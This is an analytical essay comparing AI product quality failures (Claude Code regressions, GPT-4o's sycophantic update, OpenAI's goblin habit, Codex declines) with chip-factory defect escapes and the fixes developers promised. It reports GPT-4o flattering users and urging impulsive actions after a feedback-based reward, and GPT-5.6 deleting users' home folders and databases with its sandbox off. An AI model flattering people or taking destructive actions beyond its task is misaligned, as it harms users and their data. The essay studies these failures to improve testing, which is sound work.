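Anthropic had set Claude Opus 4.6's default reasoning effort to high in Claude Code, but the model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results much faster, so the company made it the default and explained why in a message inside the program. Users soon complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on medium, and the company eventually restored the old default. Its tests had detected the loss of quality, but Anthropic misjudged how much quality users would give up for speed. In a factory, the equivalent fault would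 be a badly chosen target rather than a process that was off target.

The deletion bug came from an attempt to save money and time. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the record of a session, so the reasons for earlier edits are available to the model at each step. Anthropic stores recently processed text in a cache, which makes the next request cheaper, but clears the cache when a session is idle. Users who returned after an hour therefore had to pay to process the whole record again. Anthropic decided to shorten the record by deleting the old reasoning once, when the user returned.

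Instead, the software deleted Claude's earlier reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session and kept only the latest block. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning behind the current work disappeared. Claude could still see what it had done, but less and less of why. Users reported that it was forgetful, repeated itself and made odd tool choices. The deletions also stopped the cache from working, which Anthropic believes is why some people reached their usage limits sooner than expected. To a user, this would have looked like drift within a session, although the cause was a sudden change to the software.

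Anthropic added the length limit because its new model, Claude Opus 4.7, was wordy. The prompt asked for at most 25 words between tool calls and at most 100 in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. On one of these, the length limit caused a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, so Anthropic removed it.

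A single bad result among many evaluations can be chance, and Anthropic doesn't give the number of evaluations or tasks. But the drop appeared in two models, and removing one line has very little downside, so acting on it was sensible.

Outsiders had almost no chance of measuring a drop that small. If the share of tasks solved fell from 58% to 55%, a tester would need about 2,100 tasks for an 80% chance of detecting it. MarginLab runs 50 tasks a day, so it would have needed 43 days, but the line was live for only four days.

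### Why Anthropic took so long to find the faults

Anthropic started investigating complaints in early March, but at first it struggled to distinguish them from normal variation in user feedback. Each change affected different people at different times, so together the changes looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. It was also hard to infer causes from symptoms, because the deletion bug alone led to complaints about both forgetfulness and usage limits, while either lower effort or missing reasoning could make Claude seem less intelligent.

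A fault that affects few sessions barely changes the total number of complaints. Suppose 2% of sessions normally lead to a complaint, and a bug raises this to 6% in the one session in 20 that has been idle for an hour. The overall rate rises only from 2% to 2.2%. To see the tripled rate among idle sessions, engineers would have to think of separating those sessions before they knew about the bug.

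Complaints can also peak after the fault has been fixed. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported on the complaints in Fortune on 14 April. By Anthropic's dates, the company had already fixed the effort setting and the deletion bug, and it did not add the length limit until 16 April. Users who hadn't installed the latest version may still have had the deletion bug. An engineer looking for a change that week could have found nothing.

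InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* describes an audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. Laurenzo found that Claude had moved from researching a problem first towards editing first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Anthropic's account doesn't confirm every claim in the audit, but the symptoms fit the causes Anthropic found. Fault detection on agents' logs could pick up this kind of change, provided the operator has a baseline from before it. InfoQ also reports that some users felt "gaslit" by Anthropic's early response, which implied that nothing was wrong.

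Anthropic's staff were slow to find the deletion bug partly because many of them used a separate version of Claude Code, kept for testing new features. A staff-only experiment on Anthropic's servers also made the bug harder to reproduce. Even in the public version, an unrelated change to how the program displayed reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions.

Together, these conditions make the bug easy to miss in testing. Suppose engineers run 1,000 test sessions and 20 include an idle hour. If the display change hides the bug in 18 of those, only two sessions would show it. The faulty code had already passed reviews by people and by software, several kinds of automated test, and everyday use by staff. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

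### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please the user. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. GPT-4o was working as a chatbot rather than a long-running agent, but developers update and test both in similar ways.

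The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Changes that are harmless individually can be harmful together. Suppose the rewards favour a frank answer over a flattering one by 4 points, and each of three changes moves the balance 1.5 points towards flattery. Any one change leaves the frank answer 2.5 points ahead, but all three together put the flattering one ahead by 0.5. A test that records only which answer wins would pass each change separately, while a test that also records the margin would show that each change reduces the frank answer's lead to 2.5 points.

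Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated evaluations and an A/B test, which compares the responses of a small group of users given the new version with those of users on the old one. The evaluation results generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new model. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, even though its published rules for model behaviour discouraged it and its researchers were already studying related problems.

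OpenAI's A/B test was a weak check for flattery because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data OpenAI had just used to train the model. If people reward flattery, a more flattering model will score better in both training and the test. A chip factory has the same problem when it adjusts a machine using a faulty measurement tool and then checks the product with that tool.

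Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the good test results. It launched the update and later said that this was "the wrong call".

The decision looks easier in hindsight than it was. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of the faulty updates and 20% of the good ones. Only 31% of their warnings would be right. That may be too few to justify cancelling every update they dislike, but a 31% chance of a serious fault is a good reason to wait a few days while somebody works out what feels wrong. OpenAI doesn't report how often its testers were uneasy about updates that turned out well.

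The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and feedback that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. This fault was probably easier to diagnose than the Claude Code faults because it had a clear start date and affected ChatGPT's users at nearly the same time.

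### Properties that nobody measured

The causes of these faults resemble those behind the factory escapes.

| Cause | Chip factories | AI developers |
|---|---|---|
| Unmeasured property | Polymer in TSMC's photoresist | Sycophancy in GPT-4o |
| Tests unlike real use | Intel's chipset, which worked when new | Claude Code's deletion bug |
| Overlapping small changes | Intel's oxidation and voltage faults | Claude Code in 2026, GPT-4o |
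| Warning overruled | None in the published cases | GPT-4o's expert testers |

OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its launch process after the GPT-4o update, but later that year its models developed a habit of mentioning goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The habit didn't look alarming at the time, but it became much more noticeable in GPT-5.4, which led OpenAI to investigate again.

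The investigators found that responses with ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the goblin mentions, averaging about 78 times as many per response as the rest. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, the reward it had designed to encourage this personality also favoured answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin". The habit then spread to responses without the personality. OpenAI suggests that this can happen when a developer trains a new version of a model on text that an earlier version wrote, because the new version learns the habit from that text.

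OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. The new model carried the fault forward, like a batch of wafers that had already gone through a faulty machine, and OpenAI had to add an instruction to its coding agent to suppress the goblins.

This fault did grow gradually, but across a series of new OpenAI models rather than within one unchanged model. It was mostly harmless, but a more serious habit could grow the same way if a developer compared each version only with the previous one, because the baseline would move with each version.

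### Tests unlike real use

The deletion bug resembles a latent defect in a chip, because every session worked normally until it had been idle for an hour. Testing more new sessions would not have found it. A developer who thinks to test an idle session can often simulate the hour by changing the program's clock, which is much easier than ageing a chip.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) reports that tests meant for shorter tasks missed failures that appeared when staff used a model for long ones. In response, the company paused access, built new tests from those failures and later restored limited access.

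### Small changes that overlap

Before the faults in Claude Code, Anthropic had another confusing set of overlapping faults. InfoQ (2025) describes three infrastructure bugs from August and September 2025. One sent some requests to the wrong servers and affected 16% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests in its worst hour. Another corrupted the output of some models, and a third, in a compiler, affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. Each bug had different symptoms on different platforms.

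Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, according to a passage Willison quotes in *Anthropic*. A final score can therefore stay high while mistakes increase, much as retries can hide a failing tool. Counting the mistakes that Claude corrected might have shown the problem sooner. Engineers also had trouble finding examples to study because privacy rules limited which conversations they could read.

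*Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI investigated complaints about Codex, its coding agent, and found no main cause. OpenAI's own use and main product metrics had shown no immediate sign of a problem. Engineers found several small faults, including older hardware that gave slightly worse results and a bug that made the model switch languages mid-sentence in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. They also confirmed that results got worse with each compaction in a session, and that a growing share of sessions used compaction. Some of the decline may therefore have come from changes in how people used Codex.

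Such faults are hard to test for because there are so many possible combinations. During the search, OpenAI removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of a program on or off. Sixty flags can form 1,770 pairs, so even testing every pair would be a lot of work, and a fault may need three or more flags to appear. Removing flags leaves fewer possible causes to check, just as having fewer chambers and recipes does when a chip factory traces a bad wafer.

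Tibo also credits a better way of reporting problems, which let engineers trace a bad conversation to the hardware that handled it. A fab uses the same kind of record to trace a bad lot to a chamber.

### Warnings that people overrule

None of the published factory cases describes anyone overruling a warning, but it may still happen. Companies rarely publish their internal disagreements, and the argument over whether to release a repaired chamber without test wafers is familiar. OpenAI was unusual in publicly admitting that people inside the company had doubts.

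Users can overrule warnings too. In July 2026, several developers reported that GPT-5.6 had deleted their files or databases. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) notes that OpenAI had warned of risks beforehand. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, said the deletions happened most often when users had given Codex full access to their computers and turned off both its sandbox, which restricts what it can change, and its automatic review. He said the model had tried to set up a temporary folder by redefining the variable that points to the user's home folder, and then deleted the home folder by mistake.

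Techzine points out that full access is inherently risky but that users still wouldn't have expected this. A warning leaves the decision to each user, and some will turn off the protections to save time. A rule in the harness that always blocks deletion of the home folder would protect those users too.

### What the developers promised to change

After the Claude Code faults, Anthropic announced that it would:

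- have more staff use the exact public version
- improve its automatic code reviewer and let it read more of the related code
- run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system prompt, and keep testing the effect of individual lines
- make prompt changes easier to review and audit
- apply changes meant for one model only to that model
- release any change that might reduce quality gradually, after a trial period and more evaluations
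- explain product decisions to users in more detail.

These measures match the causes fairly well, but some would have helped less than they seem to. Having more staff use the public version would have had only a modest chance of exposing the deletion bug, because the display change hid the bug there too. A longer trial might not have caught the length limit, which had already passed several weeks of testing before the broader evaluations revealed the problem.

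The evidence for the improved code reviewer is one test run after the incident. Given the related code, Opus 4.7 found the deletion bug in the change that introduced it, but Opus 4.6 did not. Anthropic already knew which change to check, and it doesn't report how often the reviewer would flag good changes.

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI promised to treat problems in areas such as deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B results are good. It also planned to improve its evaluations and A/B tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, let some users try certain updates early, and announce even small updates with their known limitations. OpenAI had already said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That could be a better measure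 than a thumbs-up, but it takes longer to collect, so a faulty update could reach more people before the result is known.

Earlier promises did not prevent later faults. According to *A postmortem of three recent issues*, Anthropic responded to the 2025 bugs with more sensitive evaluations and plans to run them continuously on its live systems. About six months later, it still couldn't reproduce the Claude Code faults at first. The new evaluations may have worked as intended. The 2026 faults were in Claude Code's harness and did not affect the API through which other software uses the models, so a test of the API alone would have passed. OpenAI moved its staff to the same Codex setup as its customers in October 2025, but Anthropic was still only promising a version of this in April 2026.

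AI Brief's *OpenAI details deployment simulation for model-risk forecasting* (2026) describes a newer method meant to make tests more realistic. Before releasing a new model, OpenAI replays past conversations with it, with protections for users' privacy. OpenAI reports that this improved its estimates of how often models would misbehave after launch and made the models less likely to recognise that they were being tested. For coding agents, it simulates the tool calls so that nothing happens on live systems. But if the new agent makes a different call from the old one, the simulator has to invent the result, and its errors could build up over a long task. A replay that bypasses the harness would also miss a fault like the deletion bug.
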